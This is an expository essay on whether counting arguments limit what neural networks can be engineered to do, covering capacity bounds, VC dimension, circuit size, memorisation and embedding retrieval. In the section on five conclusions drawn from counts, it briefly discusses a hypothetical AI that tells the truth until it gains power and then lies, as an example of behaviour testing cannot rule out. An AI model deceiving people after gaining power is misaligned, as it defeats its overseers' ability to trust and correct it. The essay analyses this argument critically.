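# Whether counting arguments limit what neural networks can be engineered to do

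## What a counting argument claims, and what it counts

A counting argument compares the sizes of two sets and draws a conclusion about what is possible or likely. In debates about neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems, one set is usually enormous and contains all the ways someone could configure the network, or all the situations it could meet. The other set contains the configurations an engineer wants, or the situations an engineer has time to examine. The simplest version is that nobody could engineer a particular behaviour into a network because it has too many possible configurations, or could meet too many situations.

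The philosopher Arvan (2025) makes a counting argument in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion article for Scientific American. He writes that ChatGPT appears to consist of around 100 billion simulated neurons with around 1.75 trillion adjustable numbers. Because people can type anything into it and put it in any number of situations, he argues, the number of functions it could learn is effectively infinite, while researchers only ever observe a tiny part of what it might do. He concludes that trying to align AI with human values is a fool's errand. He refers to adjustable numbers, situations and functions, which are three different quantities. A network small enough to write out in full shows how much these quantities can differ.

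### Settings, functions and behaviours

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units, called neurons after the cells that loosely inspired them. Each connection between units has a strength, its weight. The smallest case worth studying is a single threshold unit with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each either 0 or 1. The unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant $b$, and outputs 1 if

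$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b > 0$$

and 0 otherwise. The constant is adjustable too, so it counts here as one of the weights. A *weight setting* is one complete choice of all the adjustable numbers, in this case three of them.

A *function* maps every allowed input to an output. Two binary inputs can arrive in four combinations (00, 01, 10 and 11), and a function assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are $2^4 = 16$ functions. These include AND, which outputs 1 only on 11; OR, which outputs 1 on everything except 00; and XOR ("exclusive or"), which outputs 1 when the inputs differ.

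The setting (1, 1, −1.5) computes AND. So does (2, 2, −3), because multiplying all three numbers by the same positive factor never changes the output. So does (1, 1, −1.2), which is not a multiple of either. Infinitely many settings compute AND, yet all the unit's settings together compute only 14 of the 16 functions. Khapra's lecture slides, *CS7015 (Deep Learning)*, tabulate all 16 and leave students to verify that XOR and its negation are the exceptions.

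Computing XOR would require four inequalities to hold. Input 00 must give 0, so $b \le 0$. Inputs 10 and 01 must give 1, so $w_1 + b > 0$ and $w_2 + b > 0$. Input 11 must give 0, so $w_1 + w_2 + b \le 0$. Adding the two middle inequalities gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2b > 0$, and adding the other two gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2b \le 0$. These two results contradict each other, and reversing the inequalities gives the same contradiction for the negation of XOR. Geometrically, no straight line separates corners 01 and 10 of a square from corners 00 and 11.

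A network with a hidden layer, meaning units between the inputs and the output, can compute XOR. The lecture notes *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) give exact weights for such a network. Two hidden units each add up the inputs. One fires when the sum exceeds ½, which makes it an OR unit, and the other fires when the sum exceeds 1½, which makes it an AND unit. The output unit subtracts the AND unit's value from the OR unit's and fires when the difference exceeds ½.

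| Input | OR unit | AND unit | Difference | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Reversing every sign in the output unit gives the negation of XOR. For each of the other 14 functions, one hidden unit can compute the function and the output unit can copy it. So this network, with nine adjustable numbers, can compute all 16 functions, while the single unit, with three, can compute only 14. The number of possible settings cannot explain the difference, because the two infinite sets of settings are the same size. Triples of real numbers can be paired one to one with lists of nine, with none left over. The difference comes from the rule that assigns to each weight setting $\theta$ the function $f_\theta$ it computes. This rule is the *weight-to-function map*, which Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) call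 the parameter-function map in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*.

The two middle columns of the table show *activation states*, the numbers a network holds while it processes one input. The activations change from row to row, while the weights stay the same. Two binary hidden units have four conceivable joint states, but no input produces the state "OR off, AND on". The number of conceivable activation states can therefore exceed the number that occur, just as the number of settings can exceed the number of functions.

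Engineers usually want a *behaviour*, a property that many functions may share, rather than one complete function. For example, "outputs 0 when both inputs are off" is a behaviour that 8 of the 16 functions have. The single threshold unit can compute seven of those eight, all but XOR, so its inability to compute XOR doesn't stop a designer from getting this behaviour. The *target* is whatever the designer wants the network to have, whether one exact function or a behaviour.

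A large network gets its weights from training, which starts with more or less arbitrary numbers and changes them in small steps. At each step, a program runs the network on an example, measures the error in its output, and nudges each weight in the direction that reduces the error. A person can do this by hand for a threshold unit. *Machine learning with neural networks* prescribes that, after a wrong answer, a small multiple of the input be added to the weights if the output was too low and subtracted if it was too high. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two stages of training for language models. Pre-training exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio. Post-training then refines it with narrower datasets, or with rewards for desirable outputs and penalties for undesirable ones. Every step in either stage depends on the examples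 and the error measure, so training selects among weight settings rather than drawing one at random.

### The pigeonhole principle

Counting arguments mostly rely on the fact that if there are more holes than pigeons, some hole stays empty. *The Hardest Explicit Construction* (Korten, 2021) discusses this as the "empty pigeonhole principle." The familiar pigeonhole principle covers the opposite case, in which there are more pigeons than holes, so two pigeons must share. In a counting argument about a neural network, the pigeons are the weight settings and the holes are the functions. Each setting computes exactly one function, so if there are fewer settings than functions, the network cannot compute every function.

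The principle rules out nothing for the threshold unit with real-valued weights, because the unit has infinitely many settings and there are only 16 functions. It was the inequalities that ruled out XOR. Now suppose the hardware can store only +1 or −1 for each of the three numbers. There are then 8 settings for 16 functions, so at least 8 functions must be missing. The 8 settings compute AND, the negation of OR, the constant 1, "$x_1$ or not $x_2$", "$x_2$ or not $x_1$", and the constant 0 three times. That makes six functions computed and ten missing. The principle gives a minimum of only 8 because it doesn't account for settings that compute the same function. It also doesn't identify which functions are missing. One of them is OR, which an unrestricted unit can easily compute.

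Larger cases work the same way. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2019) describes an experiment on a threshold unit with seven inputs and eight adjustable numbers, each stored in three bits. The experimenters ran through all $2^{24}$ settings, about 16.8 million, and recorded which function each one computed. Seven binary inputs allow $2^{128}$ functions, so even without the results, the principle guarantees that the unit can compute at most one in every $2^{104}$ of them.

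The theorem proves that some functions are missing, but not which ones or whether anyone wants them. Nearly all of the $2^{128}$ functions are patternless tables of 128 zeros and ones that no engineer would request. Some function that engineers do want may also be missing, as OR was, but we can't tell from the count.

Naming a missing item can itself be hard. Claude Shannon proved by counting that some functions need enormous circuits, and Korten notes that arguments of this general type are still the only way to be certain that such functions exist. The abstract version of the problem, called range avoidance, is to take a rule that turns short strings of bits into longer ones and find a long string that the rule never produces. A random guess will very probably work, but *Hardness of Range Avoidance and Proof Complexity Generators from Demi-Bits* (2025) cites a result by Ilango, Li and Williams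 that the problem is hard for deterministic algorithms, given two unproven assumptions, one about the secure scrambling of programs and one about the length of mathematical proofs. So proving that a network misses some function, or even almost all functions, falls far short of proving that it misses the particular function an engineer wants.

### Five conclusions drawn from counts

People use large counts to support at least five claims: that no weight setting produces the desired behaviour, that nobody can find such a setting, that the designer cannot specify the behaviour, that nobody can confirm the behaviour on all inputs, and that a typical trained network will lack it. One of these claims can be true while others are false, and a count alone does not establish any of them.

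The claim that **no setting has the behaviour** is true of the single threshold unit and XOR. It requires the premise that the network cannot compute any function with the wanted behaviour. A count of the functions a network can compute cannot establish this premise by itself, because it doesn't show which functions are missing. The premise is also often false. Mingard and colleagues prove that networks with wide enough hidden layers can express all $2^{2^n}$ functions of $n$ binary inputs, although the width their construction requires grows steeply with $n$.

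A setting can exist and still be impossible to find. XOR was in roughly that position for years. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved both that a single layer cannot compute XOR and that networks with hidden layers can represent every Boolean function. According to the course text *Breaking Through*, it took 17 years, until 1986, for backpropagation to make such networks trainable. To show that a setting can't be found, a counting argument needs the premise that no practical method does much better than trying candidates blindly. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, an essay against all such arguments, Gyges finds this premise in a 2024 paper by Iris van Rooij and coauthors, who claim to have proved that learning human-like intelligence from data is intractable. On Gyges's reading, the core of their case is that a fifteen-minute conversation has about $10^{270}$ possible situations.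 Gyges replies that behaviours resemble one another, so a search can move from one that half works to one that works better, as evolution does. A protein for seeing green is extremely improbable from scratch, but about 96% of it is already present in the protein for seeing red. This reply defeats the blind-search premise, but it doesn't show that good search exists for every target, and someone still has to invent the method, which took 17 years in the case of XOR.

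*The Alignment Trap* (2025) argues that **the designer cannot say which behaviour is wanted**. It says people use machine learning because they cannot list all the necessary safety rules, yet making the result safe requires examples that only such a list could generate. The argument assumes, without stating it, that specifying a behaviour means listing its cases. But a short rule can also do this, as when the five words "true when the inputs differ" replace the four-row table for XOR. People disagree about whether "safe" has a comparably short definition, and the number of cases does not settle the question.

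Arvan's main concern is that nobody can confirm a network's behaviour on all inputs. He compares two functions, "tell humans the truth" and "tell humans the truth" until a set moment of gaining power, then lie. Both fit every observation made before that moment. The same problem arises with two binary inputs. Suppose a tester tries 00, 01 and 10 and gets 0, 1 and 1. OR and XOR both fit these results and differ only on the untested input 11. But if the tester also knows that the device is a single threshold unit, the output for 11 must be 1, because no such unit computes XOR. Arvan's argument therefore needs the premise that nothing anyone can learn about a network ties its untested outputs to its tested ones. He asserts something like this when he says that research into a model's inner workings also rests on a tiny subset of possible scenarios. That is plainly wrong for a unit with three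 weights. For a model with a trillion weights, it is a claim about what such research can show now and in the future, and the number of weights alone does not prove it.

The last claim is that **a typical trained network will lack the behaviour**, because networks without it vastly outnumber networks with it. Gyges attributes this reasoning to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation known for its warnings about advanced AI, and quotes a statement that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". Some defenders reply that the size of the space of minds is meant to show only that a hostile mind is possible, a far weaker claim that needs no premise about likelihood. The claim about typical networks does need such a premise, namely that training picks out networks roughly in proportion to their number. That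 proportion depends on whether we count functions or settings. In the unit restricted to +1 and −1, the constant 0 is one of six computable functions but takes up three of the eight settings, so its chance is 1/6 if all functions are equally likely and 3/8 if all settings are. Mingard and colleagues call the assumption that all functions are equally likely a naive null model. An unrestricted unit trained by the hand rule on the four rows of AND ends up computing AND whatever weights it started from, a result that neither fraction gives any reason to expect.

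## How many functions a network of fixed size can represent

There are $2^{2^n}$ yes/no functions of $n$ binary inputs, one for each way of filling in a table with $2^n$ rows. Suppose a network has $W$ weights and the hardware stores each one in $b$ bits. A weight setting is then a string of $Wb$ bits, which makes $2^{Wb}$ settings, and each setting computes one function. By the pigeonhole principle, the network can represent every function only if

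$$2^{Wb} \ge 2^{2^n}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad Wb \ge 2^n.$$

So the network needs at least one bit of storage for every row of the table. If it has fewer, its settings can represent at most a fraction $2^{Wb-2^n}$ of the functions, and each missing bit halves that fraction. This argument is sound and doesn't depend on how the network is trained. Letting the network compute for longer doesn't raise this limit, because a deterministic program with fixed weights still gives only one answer to each input.

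To be able to represent every function of $n$ binary inputs, a network needs at least $2^n$ bits of weights, so the requirement doubles with each extra input. A trillion weights at 16 bits each hold $1.6\times10^{13}$ bits, which is between $2^{43}$ and $2^{44}$. Such a network therefore cannot represent all the functions of 44 binary inputs. Six characters of plain English text exceed that input size, since they take up 48 bits in the usual encoding.

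Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{10}$ two-token prompts and $10^{15}$ three-token prompts. Suppose a designer makes a list that marks each prompt yes or no, for example to specify which ones the model should refuse. A list for the two-token prompts takes $10^{10}$ bits, a tiny part of the model's storage, so counting doesn't rule out any such list. A list for the three-token prompts takes $10^{15}$ bits, about 62 times as many bits as the model holds. The model can therefore represent at most one in every $2^{9.84\times10^{14}}$ of these lists, and a network would need at least 62.5 trillion 16-bit weights to be able to represent them all. If trained networks store far fewer than 16 bits per weight, the practical limit is tighter.

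Tolerating mistakes helps surprisingly little. Suppose the designer accepts wrong answers on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the $N$ prompts, with $\varepsilon$ below one half. Each setting then serves for every list that differs from its own answers in at most $\varepsilon N$ places, and there are at most $2^{H(\varepsilon)N}$ of those, where

$$H(\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon-(1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon).$$

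Together, all the settings can match at most $2^{Wb+H(\varepsilon)N}$ of the $2^N$ lists with an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$. In the three-token case $Wb$ is $0.016N$, so the settings cover a negligible share of the lists unless $H(\varepsilon)$ reaches about 0.984, at an error rate of about 42.5%. For nearly every list, even the best setting of a trillion weights gets at least 42.5% of the prompts wrong, compared with 50% for tossing a coin.

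### How close networks come to the limit

The number of settings is only an upper bound on the number of functions a network can compute, and some architectures compute far fewer. *On Functions Computed on Trees* (Farhoodi, Filom and colleagues, 2019) counts the functions that a fixed tree of two-input units can compute when each input enters the tree once and each unit can be any of the 16 functions of two bits. With three inputs, the tree has two units and so $16^2 = 256$ settings. There are also exactly 256 functions of three bits, so the pigeonhole principle doesn't rule out the tree computing all of them, but the tree computes only 88. For $n$ inputs, the number of computable functions is $(2\cdot 6^n+8)/5$, which gives 520 of the 65,536 functions of four inputs.

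Other architectures nearly reach the limit. Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*, study networks of threshold units in which every connection has a weight of 0 or 1. Each unit also has a multiplier of −1, 0 or 1 and a whole-number constant. With $w$ connections, $m$ units and a widest hidden layer of $d$ units, they bound the count by

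$$\log_2(\text{number of functions}) \le w + m\,(\log_2 3 + \log_2 2d).$$

Connections account for most of the bits needed to specify the network. Ten layers of 1,000 units, where each unit receives 1,000 values, have 10 million connections, while the multipliers and constants add only about 125,000 bits.

Harel and colleagues also prove a result in the other direction, that for any yes-or-no labels on any $N$ inputs, some network 14 layers deep reproduces the labels. If half the labels are yes, the network needs about $N$ one-bit weights, plus terms that grow more slowly with $N$. Fewer weights suffice if the labels are lopsided. The construction uses a generator that expands a short seed into a long table of zeros and ones. Some seed always produces a table that matches the labels, and the network computes the table's entry for the given input. So a network can store nearly one arbitrary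 label per one-bit weight, although the theorem doesn't guarantee that training would find the right weights.

### Circuits with any wiring

These counts take the wiring of the network as given, but for almost all functions, no rearrangement of the units would get round the limit. *The Synthesis of Two Terminal Switching Circuits* (Shannon, 1949) showed that almost every function of $n$ bits needs a circuit of about $2^n/n$ gates or more, where each gate combines two bits into one. The result applies to neural networks because a digital chip that runs one is itself a circuit of such gates.

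Beame (2008), in *Circuit Size versus Uniform Complexity*, gives a short proof for circuits made of AND, OR and NOT gates. A description of a circuit with $S$ gates lists each gate's operation and the sources of its two inputs. Each input comes from one of the $S$ gates, the $n$ inputs or the constants 0 and 1, so there are at most $3(S+n+2)^2$ possibilities per gate. The description also specifies which gate is the output. Renumbering the gates doesn't change what a circuit computes, so the total can be divided by $S!$, the number of ways to number them, leaving at most $(12eS)^{S+1}$ functions. In bits, that is roughly $S\log_2 S$, which doesn't reach $2^n$ until $S$ is about $2^n/n$.

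The limit is also almost exactly achievable. Beame and Sabharwal (2004), in *Circuit Complexity and the Polytime Hierarchy*, credit Lupanov with proving in 1965 that $2^n/n$ gates plus a smaller-order term are enough for every function. A typical function therefore needs about as many gates as the worst one.

A three-token prompt fits in 51 bits, at 17 bits per token. Beame's count, extended to every kind of two-input gate, shows that nearly every way of assigning yes or no to each of the $10^{15}$ possible prompts needs a circuit of more than 19 trillion gates.

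### Weights with unlimited precision

A network with real-valued weights has infinitely many settings, so counting settings no longer limits what it can represent. A limit still comes from counting the different patterns of yes and no that the network can produce on a finite set of inputs. This count is always finite, and for ordinary networks it is far smaller than the number of possible patterns once the set of inputs is large enough.

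For a single threshold unit, a formula that Thomas Cover published in 1965 gives the exact number. Let the unit have $N$ adjustable numbers, counting its constant, and let there be $P$ inputs in general position, which for two-dimensional inputs means that no three lie on a line. Write $C(P,N)$ for the number of patterns. Now add one more input. Every old pattern extends with at least one label for the newcomer. It extends with both labels exactly when the unit's dividing line can pass through the new point without changing the old labels. Forcing the line through a point uses up one adjustable number, so $C(P,N-1)$ patterns extend both ways. Hence

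$$C(P+1,N) = C(P,N)+C(P,N-1), \qquad C(P,N) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\binom{P-1}{k}.$$

For the two-input unit, with $N=3$ and $P=4$, the formula gives $2(1+3+3) = 14$, which matches the 14 functions it can compute.

When $P$ is at most $N$, the unit can produce all $2^P$ patterns. At $P = 2N$ it can produce exactly half, and for large $N$ the fraction falls abruptly around that point. A unit with 1,000 adjustable numbers can produce all but about one in a million of the patterns on 1,800 inputs, but only about one in 100,000 of the patterns on 2,200. For this reason people call $2N$ the unit's capacity, and extra decimal places in the weights do not raise it.

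A related measure, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, applies to networks of any depth. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which a network can produce every pattern of outputs. For a threshold unit with $d$ real inputs, it is $d+1$ (Petersen and Zech, 2025, *Mathematical theory of deep learning*), so the two-input unit has a VC dimension of 3. If a network's VC dimension is below $m$, then for every set of $m$ inputs there is some pattern the network cannot produce.

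Many modern networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs its weighted sum when that is positive and 0 otherwise. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, bound the VC dimension of such networks by counting regions of weight space. Hold one input fixed and vary the weights. The output is a polynomial in the weights, with different polynomials in different parts of the space, and the answer flips only where the output crosses zero. With $m$ inputs, these boundaries cut weight space into regions, and every setting within one region gives the same $m$ answers. The number of regions grows like a power of $m$, whereas the number of conceivable patterns is $2^m$ and must eventually overtake it. For the largest VC dimension $D$ that $W$ weights in $L$ layers can have, they prove

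$$c\,WL\log(W/L) \le D \le C\,WL\log W,$$

where $c$ and $C$ are constants. Networks of threshold units reach only about $W\log W$ at any depth.

Depth matters in a ReLU network because a single weight can store many labels in its binary digits, and later layers can extract them. The lower bound comes from constructing a network whose first layer selects a weight and whose later layers extract that weight's digits, several at a time, until they reach the label for the given input.

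The upper bound has no unknown constants, so it can be applied to the trillion-weight example. A plain ReLU network with 100 layers of 100,000 units each has about a trillion weights, and its VC dimension is at most about $1.9\times10^{15}$. This exceeds the number of three-token prompts, $10^{15}$, so if the weights had unlimited precision, the bound would not rule out a network that handles every list of three-token prompts. It does rule out one for four-token prompts, because there are $10^{20}$ of these and the network can produce at most about $2^{4\times10^{15}}$ of their $2^{10^{20}}$ patterns. Unlimited precision therefore lets this network handle prompts at most about one token longer. Real hardware stores a fixed number of bits, so the simpler count from the start of the section applies to it anyway.

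Some activation functions, the rules that turn a unit's weighted sum into its output, do escape the bounds on VC dimension. Petersen and Zech give the example of a unit that classifies an input as positive when $\sin(wx)\ge 0$, which has a single weight and an infinite VC dimension. If $w/2\pi$ is written as a binary fraction $0.b_1b_2b_3\ldots$ and the inputs are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, each doubling shifts the binary point one place to the right, and the sign of the sine depends on whether the first digit after the point is 0 or 1. (If the digits end in an endless run of zeros, the sine can be exactly zero, but adding a 1 after the last label's digit avoids this.) The right $w$ can therefore store any finite list of labels in its digits, but a list of a million labels needs about a million correct digits. With a fixed number of bits per weight, these functions no longer escape the bounds.

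### Smooth targets and universal approximation

Considering only smooth functions reduces the count, but not enough to remove the problem. Such functions are arguably a fairer test than functions with random answers, since neighbouring inputs usually deserve similar outputs. Vardi, Reichman and colleagues (2021), in *Size and Depth Separation in Approximating Benign Functions with Neural Networks*, consider 1-Lipschitz functions of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, meaning functions whose output never changes by more than the distance the input moves. They prove that there is at least one such function that no network of moderate size approximates well. Here, moderate size means that the number of units and the bits per weight grow no faster than some fixed power of $d$. Each such network can approximate well only functions close to its own, and there are too few networks to cover all 1-Lipschitz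 functions.

A similar result holds under stricter smoothness conditions. Petersen and Zech consider functions of $d$ inputs whose derivatives up to order $k$ are at most 1 in size. We can construct many such functions by laying a grid with spacing $\varepsilon^{1/k}$ over the input space and, at each grid point, either placing a small bump with height proportional to $\varepsilon$ or leaving the surface flat. The grid has about $\varepsilon^{-d/k}$ points, and each choice of which points get bumps gives an allowed function. If a network is accurate to within half a bump's height, its output at each grid point shows whether there is a bump there. So one architecture can approximate the whole family this accurately only if its VC dimension is at least the number of grid points, which forces the network to be large. Halving the permitted error multiplies the number of grid points by $2^{d/k}$.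 With 100 inputs, that factor is $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, when $k=2$, but only 4 when $k=50$.

Petersen and Zech prove a version of the universal approximation theorem in which networks with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired, provided that the activation function is not a polynomial. The theorem applies to ReLU and every other activation in common use. It may seem to contradict the limits on networks of fixed size, and people often take it to mean that a neural network can compute anything.

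The universal approximation theorem guarantees that, for any given function and acceptable error, some network width is large enough. A counting bound instead fixes the width first and shows that networks of that width cannot represent some functions. Both can be true because the width the theorem guarantees can depend on the function. For example, a network can represent any yes/no table if each yes-row has its own hidden unit, which fires only on that row, and the output unit fires whenever any hidden unit does. The number of hidden units then equals the number of yes-rows, which is about 500 trillion for a typical table of three-token prompts.

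A version of the theorem also holds for a network of fixed size. Petersen and Zech build an activation function whose graph follows every polynomial with rational coefficients, each on its own stretch of the number line. Any continuous function on an interval lies close to one of these polynomials, so a single unit can approximate the function by shifting its input to the matching stretch. The shift picks one polynomial from an infinite list, so there is no limit to how many digits it may need. One very long weight then holds the information that would otherwise fill many weights. Petersen and Zech add that no practical algorithm could find suitable weights efficiently.

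### Which functions are out of reach

Networks of any fixed size and precision cannot compute nearly all functions once the number of inputs is large enough. The counting argument doesn't identify which functions these are, and the bounds proved for particular functions are far weaker. Zwick (1991), in *A 4n Lower Bound on the Combinational Complexity of Certain Symmetric Boolean Functions*, cites Shannon's bound for almost all functions, then proves that specific ones, such as testing whether the number of ones in the input is divisible by three, need at least about $4n$ gates in circuits that may not use XOR or its negation as a gate. For the 51 bits of a three-token prompt, $4n$ is about 200 gates, compared with more than 19 trillion for nearly every list.

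Vardi and colleagues explain why results about named functions are so scarce for neural networks too. Their own counting proof shows that some 1-Lipschitz function needs a network of more than moderate size, but it does not identify the function or establish whether any program could compute it in a reasonable time. They show that proving the same for a function computable even in exponential time would settle the famous open question of whether some problem solvable in exponential time has no circuits of moderate size. For functions that are quick to compute and do not vary too sharply, proving that one needs more than about $d\log^2 d$ units would also settle an old problem about circuits. They can prove only that one explicit function of this kind needs at least about $d/\log d$ units.

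By contrast, it is often easy to show that a network of a given size can compute a particular function. Suppose the designer wants the answer yes exactly when all three tokens of a prompt are the same. These answers form one of the $2^{10^{15}}$ possible lists, and 67 gates can compute it, with 34 comparing the tokens bit by bit and 33 combining the results. Nearly all the other lists have no description much shorter than the list itself, so a list that a designer can describe in one sentence is a rare exception, though a short description doesn't guarantee a small network.

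## Limits that counting sets on memory, retrieval and copying

Some tasks require content that has no short description. Phone numbers, birth dates and encryption keys follow no rule from which a network could work them out, so a system that has to reproduce them must store every bit somewhere. For such content, counting arguments set limits that matter for systems in use today. They restrict how many facts a language model's weights can store, which groups of documents a search engine can return if it represents each document by one vector, and how much text a model can repeat if its working memory has a fixed size.

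### Facts stored in weights

Trained networks may use much less than the full storage capacity of their weights. To measure how much they use, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048 (*How much do language models memorize?*). Each token then carries $\log_2 2048 = 11$ bits and each string carries 704, with no pattern for the model to learn. A language model assigns a probability $p$ to any string, and a standard compression method can use it to encode the string in about $-\log_2 p$ bits. If training shortens the code for a string from 704 bits to 100, the weights must hold about 604 bits of information about that string.

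The models memorised small training sets completely. As the sets grew, the total number of memorised bits rose and then levelled off. For a model with 6.86 million weights, the limit was 25.1 million bits, the content of about 36,000 strings. The average over all model sizes was 3.51 bits per weight for 16-bit weights and 3.83 for 32-bit weights, so doubling the storage per weight raised capacity by only 9%. Morris and colleagues summarise the capacity as about 3.6 bits per weight. They treat their measurements as lower bounds on capacity, because training may not find the best weights.

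Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, got a lower figure by measuring facts instead of exact strings. They invented up to 20 million people, gave each one a random birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and pronoun (47.6 bits per person, excluding the name), and turned these facts into short English biographies. They scored each model only on the probabilities it gave to the names and facts, then used a counting theorem to calculate how many bits its weights must hold to achieve that score. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, models with between 1 million and 500 million weights reached about 2 bits per weight, and none exceeded 2.3. With 100 appearances, the figure fell to about 1.

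The theorem holds only if the facts are random. As Allen-Zhu and Li point out, a designer could build any one fixed set of facts into the architecture, and the model would then need no weights to store them.

The two figures differ partly because they count different things. Morris and colleagues count every bit the model saves on an exact sequence of tokens. Allen-Zhu and Li leave out whatever the model learns about English phrasing, although this also takes up space in the weights. Their models also saw each fact in many wordings and could use it to answer questions, not just recite it. Training length differs too, since Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps with 2,048 strings per step, so a set of 36,000 strings passed through the model more than 50,000 times. Neither experiment separates these causes.

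The measured capacity per weight varies with the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the method of Morris and colleagues to another family of small models and found about 0.78 bits per weight. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a finished model, and found at least 2 bits per weight on one model. Poor training data can also reduce capacity. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed seven parts of useless text with every part of useful text, the capacity for useful facts that appeared 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Putting a special marker in front of the useful text reduced the loss to a factor of 2.

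At 3.6 bits per weight, a trillion weights would hold $3.6\times10^{12}$ bits, or 450 gigabytes. At 2 bits per weight, they would hold 250 gigabytes. The weights themselves take up 2,000 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Both capacity estimates are long extrapolations, since the largest model whose capacity Morris and colleagues measured had only 20 million weights. If 3.6 bits is right, the yes/no list for all three-token prompts is about 278 times too large for a trillion-weight model, rather than the 62 times calculated from all 16 bits of each weight.

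It's less clear how much this limits a model's knowledge of the world. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 7 billion weights could store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain. But *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion weights and 100 passes through the data. Private records can exceed the limit more easily. Storing a random 256-bit key for each of 8 billion people would take $2.05\times10^{12}$ bits, slightly more than a trillion weights could store at 2 bits each.

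*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer et al., 2025) uses a similar count to argue that language models must hallucinate, or give false answers. But a model that lacks a fact can also decline to answer or look it up.

### Documents retrieved by a single vector

Many search systems use a network to turn each document into an embedding, a vector of $d$ numbers, and each query into a vector of the same length. A document's score is the dot product of its vector with the query's vector, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. The system returns the $k$ documents with the highest scores. This is fast because the system can compute the document vectors before any query arrives, but each document's single vector then has to work for every query the document might answer.

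Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, ask how large the embedding dimension $d$ must be for every set of $k$ documents out of $n$ to be the result of some query. They scale all vectors to length 1 and, because real scores are noisy, require every document in the set to outscore every document outside it by at least $2\gamma$.

Take two different sets, $S$ and $T$, with query vectors $u_S$ and $u_T$. Some document $v_i$ belongs only to $S$, and some document $v_j$ belongs only to $T$. The first query must score $v_i$ above $v_j$ by $2\gamma$, and the second must do the reverse. Adding the two conditions gives $(u_S-u_T)\cdot(v_i-v_j)\ge 4\gamma$. Since $v_i-v_j$ has length at most 2, the two query vectors must lie at least $2\gamma$ apart. Balls of radius $\gamma$ around all the query vectors therefore don't overlap, and they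 all fit inside a ball of radius $1+\gamma$. Comparing volumes gives

$$\binom{n}{k} \le \left(1+\frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^d.$$

With a margin of $\gamma = 0.1$, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly standard, embeddings of a million documents need at least 12 dimensions to be able to return any pair of documents, 425 to return any set of 100, and 3,296 to return any set of 1,000. Web-scale search mostly uses fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest research embeddings have about 4,096. So at this margin, the bound rules out current systems only when the result sets are both large and arbitrary.

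The bound also depends on the margin. With unlimited precision and no required margin, about $2k$ dimensions are enough for any number of documents, a result that Weller and colleagues trace to a 1985 paper by Alon, Frankl and Rödl. Suppose document number $t$ has the vector $(t, t^2, \ldots, t^{2k})$. For a chosen set $t_1,\ldots,t_k$, the query vector contains the coefficients of the polynomial $-(t-t_1)^2\cdots(t-t_k)^2$, without its constant term. The polynomial is zero at the chosen documents and negative at all others, so the chosen ones get the top scores. But when the vectors are scaled to length 1, the gaps between scores become tiny as the collection grows. As with the sine unit, the construction stores information in digits that real hardware doesn't keep.

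Weller and colleagues also tested how many dimensions are enough in practice. They left out the network and adjusted the query and document vectors directly, adding documents until the optimiser could no longer make every pair of documents retrievable. It failed at 47 documents with 12 dimensions and at 626 with 45. A curve fitted to these results, extrapolated far beyond the data, suggests a limit of about 250 million documents for 4,096 dimensions. A different training objective might need fewer dimensions.

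A collection called LIMIT tests retrieval in ordinary language. It has 50,000 short documents, each listing things that an invented person likes. Each of its 1,000 queries asks who likes one particular thing, and exactly two documents answer it. All the answers come from the same 46 documents, and the queries cover nearly all of the 1,035 pairs those documents can form. A small version contains only those 46 documents. The table gives recall, the percentage of correct documents that appear among the top 100 results or the top 2.

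| System | Method | Top 100, 50,000 documents | Top 2, 46 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Keyword search | 93.6 | 97.8 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | Many vectors per document | 54.8 | 83.5 |
| Promptriever | Single vector | 18.9 | 54.3 |
| GritLM | Single vector | 12.9 | 38.4 |
| Gemini Embed | Single vector | 10.0 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3 Embed | Single vector | 4.8 | 19.0 |

The bound doesn't explain these scores. The direct optimisation showed that 12 dimensions are enough for all pairs of the 46 documents, and the single-vector models in the table have thousands. Weller and colleagues trained a model on similar queries about other things, and it still placed at most 2.8% of the correct documents in its top 10. When they trained it on the test queries, it reached 98.4% with only 32 dimensions. Suitable vectors therefore exist, but the models lack a way to produce them for queries outside their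 training data.

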